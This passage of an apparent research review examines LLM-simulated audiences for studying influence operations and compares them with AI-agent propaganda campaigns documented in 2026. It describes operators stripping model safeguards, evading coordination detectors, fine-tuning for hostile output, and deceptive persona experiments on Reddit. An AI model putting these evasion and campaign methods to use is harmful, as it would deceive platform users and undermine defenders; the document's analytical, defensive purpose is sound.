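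If judges disagreed this much about persuasiveness, IO Factory's results would depend heavily on which judge it used. In the fishery example, replacing the judge could cut the persuasiveness score from 0.6 to about 0.26, and the change in belief from 0.0216 to 0.0094. Olejnik and colleagues use the same judge for the runs with and without operators, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't establish that either number is right. The same model apparently also wrote the posts, so it may have been rating the kind of argument it tends to score highly. Olejnik and colleagues recommend checking judges against human ratings and repeating the runs with other judges.

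TrendSim's results on attacks also rely on a model's reports, here of the simulated users' moods. TrendSim used GLM-3-turbo to simulate 1,000 users, based on real social media accounts, reacting to ten topics. On a scale from 0 to 1, their mood averaged 0.653 without attackers, 0.614 with 10% attackers, 0.617 with 30%, and 0.610 with 50%. Almost all of the drop in average mood had therefore occurred by 10% attackers. On topics that were already gloomy, mood was almost the same with 50% attackers as with none.

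This might be a saturation effect. Users see only the top comments unless they ask for more, so a few attackers may be enough to spoil what most users read. Or GLM-3-turbo might report roughly the same low mood whenever it sees anything nasty. The first explanation is easy to check by counting how many malicious comments each user saw in the simulator's logs. Researchers would need data from real people to find out whether their moods would level off in the same way.

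### Checking simulated audiences against people

One of the few comparisons between simulated audiences and real people comes from work on promoting news. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, 13,835 agents run by GPT-4o-mini browsed feeds of 40 real posts from X and could like, comment, repost or follow. Some feeds contained extra news stories. The researchers compared the effect of these stories with the results of a field experiment by Yu and colleagues (2024), which nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news.

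The two experiments used different platforms and measured different behaviour, so to compare them the researchers divided each effect by the size of the intervention. On YouTube, news rose by 11.99 percentage points as a share of people's recommendations and by 16.29 points as a share of the videos they watched, a ratio of 1.36. When the simulation replaced two posts in each feed with news, news rose by 4.93 points as a share of the feed and by 6.55 points as a share of engagement, a ratio of 1.33. With four news posts, the ratio was 1.11.

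The test is easy to do well on, so the apparently close agreement is weak evidence. A program that clicked on posts at random would score about 1, because a 5-point rise in news's share of the feed would raise its share of clicks by 5 points. The result with four posts is closer to that score than to the human figure. Agreement in direction is also weak evidence, because almost any audience will engage with more news if it sees more.

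The same experiment had a more worrying result for simulated campaigns. When the researchers moved the two extra news posts to the first and third places in the feed, engagement with news rose to about seven times what it was when the same number of news posts stayed where they were. In the unmodified feeds, the first three of the 40 posts received 70% of all engagement, and a post at the top did equally well whether or not it was news.

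People also prefer the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, while the model receives the whole feed as one long prompt. The researchers therefore warn against taking the size of the effect literally. In a simulated campaign, an operator could seem very persuasive mainly because its posts happened to appear first. Shuffling the same posts within each prompt would show how much of the response depends on their content.

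Engagement also rose by about half when the same news stories appeared to come from celebrities instead of news organisations. Because the text was identical, the difference shows how GPT-4o-mini responds to the name on a post, but nobody has run a comparable experiment on people. A researcher could use this result to design one about fake accounts that impersonate well-known figures.

The YouTube comparison checks engagement only for added news. The posts were real, so it doesn't show how an audience would respond to generated ones. It also doesn't test whether agents change their beliefs as people do. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, studied something closer to persuasion, people's well-established tendency to consider a claim truer if they have seen it before. Many campaigns rely on repetition, so a simulated audience should share this tendency.

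The researchers had four small models play a social media user who scrolls through five short feeds. One statement appeared in all five. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. If repetition raises only the truth rating, or raises it most, the model resembles people who mistake familiarity for truth. If repetition raises all the ratings about equally, the model may just rate familiar statements higher in general.

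| Model | Effect on truth rating | Effect on importance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | -0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | -0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Gemma behaved most like people, and Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that it may be the most realistic of the four models for simulating misinformation. Qwen was equally susceptible to repetition but rated the repeated statements even higher for importance than for truth. GPT-5-nano was not susceptible, and rated the repeated statements as slightly less interesting. The same campaign of repetition could therefore succeed with an audience simulated with Gemma and fail with one simulated with GPT-5-nano.

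The experiment compared the model's ratings of statements presented to it five times with its ratings of new statements. It included no ratings of statements presented once, so it can't show whether the later repetitions added to the effect of the first. A researcher would need to know that to study whether fifty operators repeating a claim are more effective than five.

Differences between the statements accounted for about 24% of the variation in ratings, and differences between the surrounding feeds for about 25%. A claim about a dying fishery might therefore seem more or less credible depending on the unrelated posts around it. But repeated runs with exactly the same feed produced practically identical ratings, even at a high temperature. Close agreement between repeated runs can thus make a simulated audience look more reliable than it is. To test whether a campaign's effect is robust,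 researchers also have to vary the feeds and the model.

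## What AI-run influence operations look like in practice

Comparing the simulations with real campaigns is another way to judge them. If real operators work differently from simulated ones, a detector or moderation rule that works in a simulation may fail on a real platform.

### Agents that ran the accounts

The closest known counterparts to IO Factory, the simulation with ten campaign phases, became public in September 2026. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had let AI agents run campaigns on platforms such as Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok.

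The operators started with open Chinese models. In most cases they turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts or manipulating discussions. Hundreds of agents then opened accounts, filled them with false posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages. US officials, who spoke anonymously, said this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. People who knew about the campaigns called them crude.

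The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026). They posted popular memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and criticised the Republican Party. They were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers. The audience may have been much smaller, because one person can follow several accounts, some followers may be fake, and followers don't necessarily read the posts.

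The newspaper traced two other campaigns to private Israeli companies. One company, IntelEye, built its agents on the Chinese model DeepSeek and had them post both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of an election. IntelEye bought the accounts before handing them to the agents, so the agents didn't handle every stage of this campaign. Only about 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts it bought worked, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). The agents left comments to boost engagement, but IntelEye's co-founder said they were not very successful. He also denied that the company runs influence campaigns and described the work as research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. If so, IntelEye ran its tests on real voters, which academics use simulations to avoid.

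### When the model does the paperwork

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers an operation it calls Dark Clark and an Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines. OpenAI rates Dark Clark as reaching further than any other operation it has exposed, and Dark Clark used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior.

Dark Clark, a Russian influence operation, targeted Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. At least some of the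 operation's false claims became well known enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

People did much of the other work. The operators used the invented name Mia Clark to hire and pay researchers in Latin America, who staffed a front organisation called the Social Research Center. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (2026) reports that OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many containing original research. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling this the most complex attempt at a front identity it had disrupted in two and a half years.

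The operators also claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. But it warns that the operators also took credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with.

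OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads into public discussion. Dark Clark is the first category 5 operation that OpenAI has disrupted. The rating covers the whole operation, so it doesn't measure what ChatGPT contributed. ChatGPT seems to have written only a small share of the public material.

Bogus Bylines shows more clearly what generated text can achieve, because its operators used ChatGPT for both articles and comments. They invented seven Western journalists, polished long articles about the conflict between the US and Iran, and drafted pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of their articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes,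 views or replies. OpenAI put the articles in category 4 and the comments in category 2.

The operators may have worked harder on the articles. But an article also benefits from the audience and reputation of the outlet that publishes it, while a fake account has to find its own readers. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo similarly told Michigan Public (2024) that a campaign will struggle if it can't put its content in front of people in a credible way.

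A Russian operation from August 2026 used ChatGPT mostly for social media and reached fewer people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the operators promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel, with generated posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They also generated replies to real Substack users, usually asking them to follow the institute. Most posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of category 3.

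Of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere. The site's reports on individual countries were often polemical, and one claimed that "France was opened like a safe with historical capital". That line is livelier than AuraSight's emotionally flat posts, but OpenAI says its models didn't write it.

### Earlier cases and the wider pattern

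Influence operations have mixed human and generated work for some time. None of those that OpenAI had disrupted by May 2024 relied on generated content alone.

GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes Sneer Review, an operation that often generated both a post and the comments replying to it. It also generated criticism of a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party, then a long article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash. The operators also had ChatGPT write a performance review describing how they ran the operation, and OpenAI found that the accounts' behaviour closely matched it. Documents like this could help researchers design simulated operators, since they describe a real procedure that has been checked against what the accounts did.

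More recently, propagandists have used language models for much more than writing posts. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, gives several examples in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), an article for Lawfare. Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to produce articles. According to the article, generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but it is still unclear whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

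Quality has improved unevenly. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy write in *Cheap Tricks* that researchers expected generative AI to make operations more sophisticated, but their report is about "AI slop", meaning cheap, low-quality generated material. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a model can correct a foreign operator's English without making the post worth reading. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

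OpenAI says that among the 30 covert operations it has exposed, those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. The placements may not be the cause, because operations that can afford researchers or plausible journalists probably have other advantages.

### What the simulations include and leave out

| Feature | Observed operations | Simulations described so far |
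|---|---|---|
| Human direction | People choose the aims, hire staff and report to superiors | Trainers direct exercises; in IO Factory, the manager is an agent |
| Established accounts | IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, of which about 1,000 worked | IO Factory's operators build a presence first; many others start with working accounts |
| Fake journalists and institutions | Seven false bylines and two false research institutes | AuraSight has news accounts, but no editors for operators to deceive |
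| Images and video | Both | Mostly text |
| Mass commenting | Common | Well covered |
| Several platforms | Four or five in some campaigns | Usually one |
| Low engagement | Common for posts and comments | Operators often reach most users |

The simulations best reproduce mass commenting, which seems to be one of the less effective tactics real operators use. Comments may still influence people who read them without responding, but a simulation that includes only comments leaves out the methods with the widest known reach.

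The most serious mismatch between simulations and real operations may be engagement. In Orlando and colleagues' most organised setting, operator posts averaged 1.19 reposts each from an audience of 40 ordinary users, or about 3% of them. At that rate, a post by the Iranian accounts that reached 80,000 followers would have received about 2,400 reposts. In the comparison of three tactics, even a few operators who replied to a popular narrative usually reached nearly everyone. This is easy in a small network, where a post competes with few others. Researchers could test how much their results depend on this lack of competition by adding ordinary posts until most operator posts get no response.

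Adding fake journalists to a simulation would require agents that play editors and decide whether to accept a pitch. It would be hard to make their decisions realistic. OpenAI found almost 100 articles that outlets had published, but nobody can calculate an acceptance rate without knowing how many pitches were rejected.

Images and video create a similar problem. OpenAI (2025) described an operation that promoted a brand called Newstop Africa with generated images and had increased its use of short videos. A simulator could describe a video to its agents in words, but they may not react to the description as people would to the video. AI tools may now pick up a fake's claims as well. In autumn 2026, a fake video with links to Russia accused James Talarico, a US Senate candidate, of misconduct, and tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign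 Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. None of the simulated audiences described above can ask a chatbot whether a rumour is true.

Human operators also leave clues that a simulation is unlikely to reproduce. One of the invented Iranian journalists claimed to be American, but X's account information showed that he was connected through an Android app in West Asia. The Burke Institute's website called Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", apparently because someone had machine-translated the phrase from a Slavic language. A simulation can't test a detector that uses such clues if its operators write fluent English and its accounts have no technical records.

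Real campaigns do not always push opinion in one direction. IntelEye's agents both supported and opposed Netanyahu, and Sneer Review both praised and criticised the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development. IO Factory measures a campaign by the average change in a belief, so a campaign that raised the belief by one point in half the audience and lowered it by one point in the other half would score zero, even though it had divided the audience.

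### Why observed cases are an imperfect yardstick

Someone caught all of these operations, and agent-run campaigns may look crude partly because crude campaigns are easier to find. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the New York Times that agents can blend in and look more like human users. The evidence might never include a campaign that did this well.

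What investigators can find also depends on the model the operators use. OpenAI can examine what people ask ChatGPT to write, but when operators run an open model on their own computers, no company has such a record. OpenAI also can't see what its users do with other models, so although it saw little campaign content from Dark Clark, the operators may have generated more elsewhere.

The companies also choose which cases to publish, and OpenAI assigns the impact ratings in its own reports. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* exposed accounts, probably from China, that had generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that debate. The finding may well be right, but outsiders can't tell which other operations the company found and didn't publish. Much of the New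 York Times investigation relies on anonymous officials.

Even a complete list of operations wouldn't answer DiResta's question about public opinion, because the Breakout Scale measures spread, not persuasion. Some campaigns may not need to persuade anyone. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russia's operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. Jackson interviewed Linvill and Patrick Warren, whose team tracked false stories about Ukraine's president as they spread from Storm-1516, a Russian campaign, through social media and into Google searches.

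Researchers can measure this kind of effect in a simulation without an LLM judge by comparing the number of posts on the campaign's topic with and without the operators. For IO Factory, this would mean also counting topics in the runs without operators. They would also have to check that simulated users take up new topics about as readily as people do, because TeleTwin's simulated channels wrote about the conflict far more than the real ones did.

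## Risks of the method and how researchers limit them

A simulator built to help defenders study influence campaigns can also help attackers plan them, which makes it a dual-use technology. In the fishery example, an operator could write ten versions of the rumour about the desalination plant, test each on the same simulated town and post only the one that did best.

### Rehearsing a campaign

Such a rehearsal would mislead an operator about what real people would believe, for the same reasons that it can mislead researchers. In IO Factory, for example, the shifts in belief depend on an update rate that its designers chose. An operator can also run a better test by posting two versions on X and counting the reposts. Researchers can't ethically do that, so simulated audiences are probably more useful to them than to propagandists. The main attraction for an operator is secrecy, since a rehearsal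 uses up no fake accounts and gives investigators nothing to find.

Rehearsing against a detector is more worrying because it requires only a copy of the detector and a collection of real posts to hide among, not a realistic audience. Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran essentially this test when they hid TeleTwin's campaigns among real Telegram channels. An operator could read their results as instructions to have a model reword every message, drop the links, spread the posts over six hours, and push the narrative once a day instead of four times. They point out that an operator loses nothing by taking the first three steps. The last step, however, cuts the campaign's output by three-quarters.

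### Who has shown an interest

Armed forces pay for some of this research. The US Office of Naval Research and the US Army supported Hicks's thesis and the work of Ng and Carley. The US Air Force's research office partly funded *Simulating hashtag dynamics with networked groups of generative agents* (2025). These grants don't show that anyone plans to use the simulators for propaganda, and Hicks and colleagues present theirs as a source of teaching material. But a program that writes posts designed to dismay readers could also write them for real influence operations.

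The clearest sign of interest in rehearsal comes from US Special Operations Command. In August 2025, The Intercept reported on a list of technologies that the command wanted from contractors. The list included AI systems for influencing foreign audiences, as well as models of individuals, groups and societies on which planners could test scenarios. The list doesn't show that anyone has built such a system or that one would work.

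The Chinese company GoLaxy is a better-documented case of automated propaganda, but not of rehearsal. Goldstein and Benson published an archive of the company's internal papers, *The GoLaxy Documents*, through Vanderbilt University. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the papers describe mining social media profiles and creating artificial personas with tools that include an open model from DeepSeek. A New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database adds that the company privately claims it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government.

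Such claims may be partly salesmanship, and GoLaxy denied the allegations in a statement to the newspaper, as Iain Thomson reported for The Register. Defense One (2025) notes that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy, but that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) discusses GoLaxy as part of a wider pattern of for-profit firms helping the Chinese Communist Party influence opinion abroad. None of these accounts reports that GoLaxy has taken the further step of testing messages on a simulated public.

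### How much a published simulator adds

Antonakaki and Ioannidis answer the dual-use objection by saying that public research already documents the strategies they simulate, so their benchmark "adds no new capability for attackers". Olejnik similarly argues that restricting access to the most powerful language models may achieve little because small open models on ordinary computers are good enough. Platform simulators are also available. *Y Social*'s developers put its code, data and ready-made configurations online in 2024 and planned a tool for setting up simulations without programming.

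The argument is convincing for writing posts, which is already cheap, but less so for the rest of an operation. Olejnik lists five components of an automated campaign: a capable model, persona prompts, memory, rules for choosing actions, and connections to real platforms with ways to hide them. He thinks the remaining obstacle is the work of combining them, not a lack of basic capability. If so, a published simulator saves an operator some work, because it may already combine the first four. It doesn't supply working accounts on a real platform, which can be hard to get, as the Israeli company IntelEye found.

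Operators can also learn something new from published measurements, such as how slowly a campaign must post to escape a detector that compares meanings. This is much harder to guess than the fact that rewording defeats a search for identical text. But defenders also need to know that posting rate, and if it were kept secret, they would trust a detector that misses slow campaigns.

On balance, the added danger seems small. Nothing published suggests that the operations OpenAI and journalists exposed in 2026 relied on simulators, and DiResta notes that their effect on public opinion is uncertain. But even a small danger needs a benefit to justify it. TeleTwin tested five detectors and found where each one fails, but the published IO Factory runs tested no defence. Olejnik and colleagues leave counter-campaigns, moderation and inoculation (warning people about manipulation in advance) to future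 work, so much of the defensive benefit is still to come.

### Text that has to be hostile

A realistic simulation of a hostile argument needs a model that will write offensive posts, but developers train their models not to. In the Spanish news study, the original models wrote so few hateful replies that a moderation system tested on their output would have had almost nothing to remove.

Language models often don't refuse outright to write such posts. The models Olejnik used never refused, and he calculates from this that the true refusal rate in his setup is very probably below 0.03%. But he asked for partisan characters, not threats or slurs, so the result doesn't show that the models would comply with every request.

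Researchers who need more hostility can ask for it in the prompt, switch to a less restricted model or fine-tune one on hostile examples. Fine-tuning creates the most lasting risk, because anyone with a copy of the fine-tuned model can generate hateful replies without needing a prompt that gets past the model's training each time. If a team releases the model so that others can check its results, people can also use it to produce abuse. The team could instead publish the rates of hateful and toxic posts and keep the model private, but then nobody else could run the simulation.

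Some projects remove the hostility instead. When Zhang and colleagues turned real users' posts into profiles for TrendSim, they had language models filter out offensive content. This keeps abuse out of the prompts but probably makes the simulated users milder than the people they represent. That matters in TrendSim because it measures how users react to trolls. It would matter less in a test of a coordination detector, which can work with polite posts if they are suspiciously similar.

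Using invented narratives also keeps the simulator from producing disinformation about real people. Antonakaki and Ioannidis argue that this doesn't weaken their test, since a coordination detector doesn't check whether a claim is true. But the name of an invented relief group appears only in the campaign's posts, which makes those posts easy to match. With such names, the detector of similar wording typically had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 on reworded posts. The AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 when the campaigns spread vague rumours without distinctive names. Two of the five campaigns with vague rumours also posted less often, so the names may not explain the whole drop. Real campaigns usually attack people whom ordinary users also mention, so the vague rumours are probably the fairer test.

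### Real people in the prompt

People whose posts are used to build a persona usually haven't agreed to it and will probably never find out. Orlando and colleagues based their simulated ordinary users on real Twitter users, and each prompt contains a name and a background summary derived from those users' data. They state that their study involved no personally identifiable information, but the summaries describe real people even if the names are invented.

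Researchers have reused a framework from *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations* (2024), in which agents are "supposed to impersonate" real users. The paper reports a strong correlation between the agents' political leanings and those of the real users. This makes the simulation more realistic but is bad for privacy, because a persona that accurately reproduces someone's political views also reveals those views, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive information.

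Zhang and colleagues were more careful to exclude celebrities, have a model condense each user's recent posts into a short description, and remove identifying information. A description is safer than the posts because anyone can find the author of a distinctive sentence with a search engine. But it is also less useful, because a user's own posts improved realism more than a persona did in Pagan and colleagues' experiments.

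The model may also attribute views to real people that they never expressed, as when Nudo and colleagues' models portrayed neutral users as partisans. If a log of such a simulation became public with the usernames attached, readers could easily mistake an invented outburst for a real one. TeleTwin carries a similar risk because its campaign channels spread false rumours in the style of real channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis limit the risk by using only public channels, analysing the simulated posts in bulk and not releasing any under a real channel's name.

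Invented people avoid most of these problems. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) offers a ready-made mayoral election in the fictional town of Storhampton, where the slightly conservative Bill runs against the slightly progressive Bradley. It recommends drawing the voters from existing collections of personas. Another scenario involves a false health warning about an unnamed household item. These scenarios are easy to share, but Storhampton has no real residents to compare with the simulated ones.

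### Posts that reach real people

In 2025, it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had tested generated comments on a public forum instead of a closed network. Over about four months, they posted more than 1,000 of them on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum whose threads Olejnik used, without telling its users. Their accounts posed as, among others, a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a second model first guessed the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the person being answered from their posting history. The prompt for this step falsely told the model that the users had consented.

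The forum's moderators made the experiment public that April. Reddit threatened legal action, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the study in a journal.

Olejnik cites a draft of the study as evidence that generated comments can persuade better than human ones, especially when a model personalises them. The study provides evidence about real people, which a simulated audience cannot. But it is hard to tell what persuaded them, because someone who thinks she is talking to a rape survivor may be moved by the claimed experience rather than the argument. The result may therefore partly reflect how well lying about one's identity works.

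Researchers can study the question more safely, but the safer methods have limits. Olejnik's own study stayed offline and didn't measure persuasion. He notes that AI companies have used posts from the same forum to test persuasion with human raters. These raters know they are in a test and judge arguments about someone else's opinion, so they may react differently from a person whose own view is being challenged.

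Posts from closed simulations could also leak by accident. *SandboxSocial* (Touzel, 2025) presents a simulator that mirrors its posts on a real Mastodon server. Mastodon servers normally exchange posts with each other, so anyone who runs such a system has to make sure its server is cut off from the others.

Datasets of generated posts can also be mistaken for real ones. SynX, the simulator that Hicks and colleagues built, saves its posts in the format that Twitter once used for downloads. This lets trainees use ordinary analysis software, but it also makes the file easy to mistake for a real collection. Oliveri and colleagues have publicly released a dataset of generated posts, which helps other researchers as long as everyone who copies it keeps the label. If the label is lost, a later team might take the posts for real ones, compare its own generated posts with them, and wrongly conclude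 that its model is very realistic. Collections from real platforms already have this problem, since Trokhymovych and colleagues cite evidence that the share of AI-generated text on social media has risen substantially since 2022.

Invented details make leaked posts easier to recognise. A post about Odria and Ethal, the invented countries in AuraSight, can only come from the simulation or from someone quoting it. TeleTwin's false links use web addresses ending in ".example", which is reserved for illustrations, so they cannot lead to a working site. A leaked post from IO Factory about trust in Russia would probably have no such marker. None of these projects reports a leak.

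### Scores quoted as forecasts

People can easily quote numbers from a simulation without their caveats, such as Olejnik and colleagues' warning that their scores don't estimate real-world persuasion. A contractor selling propaganda could advertise that a simulated campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points, and a politician could cite the same figure to demand a crackdown.

The figures also depend on choices that people who read only the headline won't know about. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) argues that the way researchers build personas drives polarisation in simulated networks. Two teams could therefore simulate the same platform and reach very different conclusions about how divided its users are.

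Researchers sometimes draw broad lessons from small simulations. Orlando and colleagues, who acknowledge that their simulation was small, suggest that platform features that reveal who is on whose side may be enough to trigger highly organised behaviour. This is worth testing on data from a real platform, but the simulation alone is not a good reason to redesign a platform.

Test results for detectors can do more direct harm, because a platform may remove accounts based on them. In TeleTwin's hardest test, a detector that found 80% of the campaign channels also flagged 16.6% of ordinary ones, and far more in some political communities than in others. If a platform had 10,000 channels, 50 of which belonged to a campaign, a detector with those rates would flag 40 campaign channels and about 1,650 innocent ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis advise against using such a detector without human review,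 but reviewers would have to clear about 41 innocent channels for every campaign channel they found.

### Safeguards and replication

The four projects below differ in what they protect and in how much an outsider can check.

| Project | Main safeguards | What outsiders can get | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuraSight (Ng and Carley) | Invented contest and countries | Prompts printed in the paper | The same prompts would work for a real event |
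| TeleTwin (Antonakaki and Ioannidis) | Fictional narratives, dead links, nothing posted online | Code, labels, message identifiers and results; the campaign generator on request | The paper shows how to avoid each detector |
| IO Factory (Olejnik and colleagues) | Warnings about what the scores mean; records of each run's prompts, models and exposures | The paper, which announces no code release | The campaigns target real attitudes, such as trust in public institutions |
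| Network of 50 agents (Orlando and colleagues) | Closed simulation; the printed prompts leave the candidate and hashtag blank | Code, prompts and an interactive dashboard | Personas based on real Twitter users |

Withholding material makes misuse harder, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. For example, readers can spot the contradiction about coordination instructions in Orlando and colleagues' paper only because its appendix describes the prompts.

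Withholding a simulation's posts can hide errors in them, as TeleTwin shows. Antonakaki and Ioannidis disclose that in campaigns where each channel was meant to restate the claim in its own voice, 3% to 6% of the narrative posts were exact duplicates, because the rewriting had failed and the program had used the original wording. They report that the detector of identical text still performed at chance level. The public files contain none of the campaign posts, so outsiders could not have found the duplicates there.

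There is also less reason to keep TeleTwin secret than a simulator of real controversies, because its narratives are harmless fictions and an operator could generate similar ones in minutes. The measured weaknesses of the detectors are more useful to an attacker, but defenders can't benefit from the study unless these are published. There is a stronger reason to withhold the simulated posts in the style of real channels, because publishing them could harm those channels.

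Other researchers can still repeat the TeleTwin experiment with their own narratives. This would better test whether the findings hold in general, but it couldn't establish whether the original figures are correct. To check those figures, they can ask for the campaign generator, which Antonakaki and Ioannidis offer to researchers without saying how they will decide who qualifies. The authors could also keep the posts private, run other people's detectors on them and return only the scores. Outsiders could then compare detectors on the same campaigns without seeing the text, but they would have to trust the authors to have generated and labelled it correctly.
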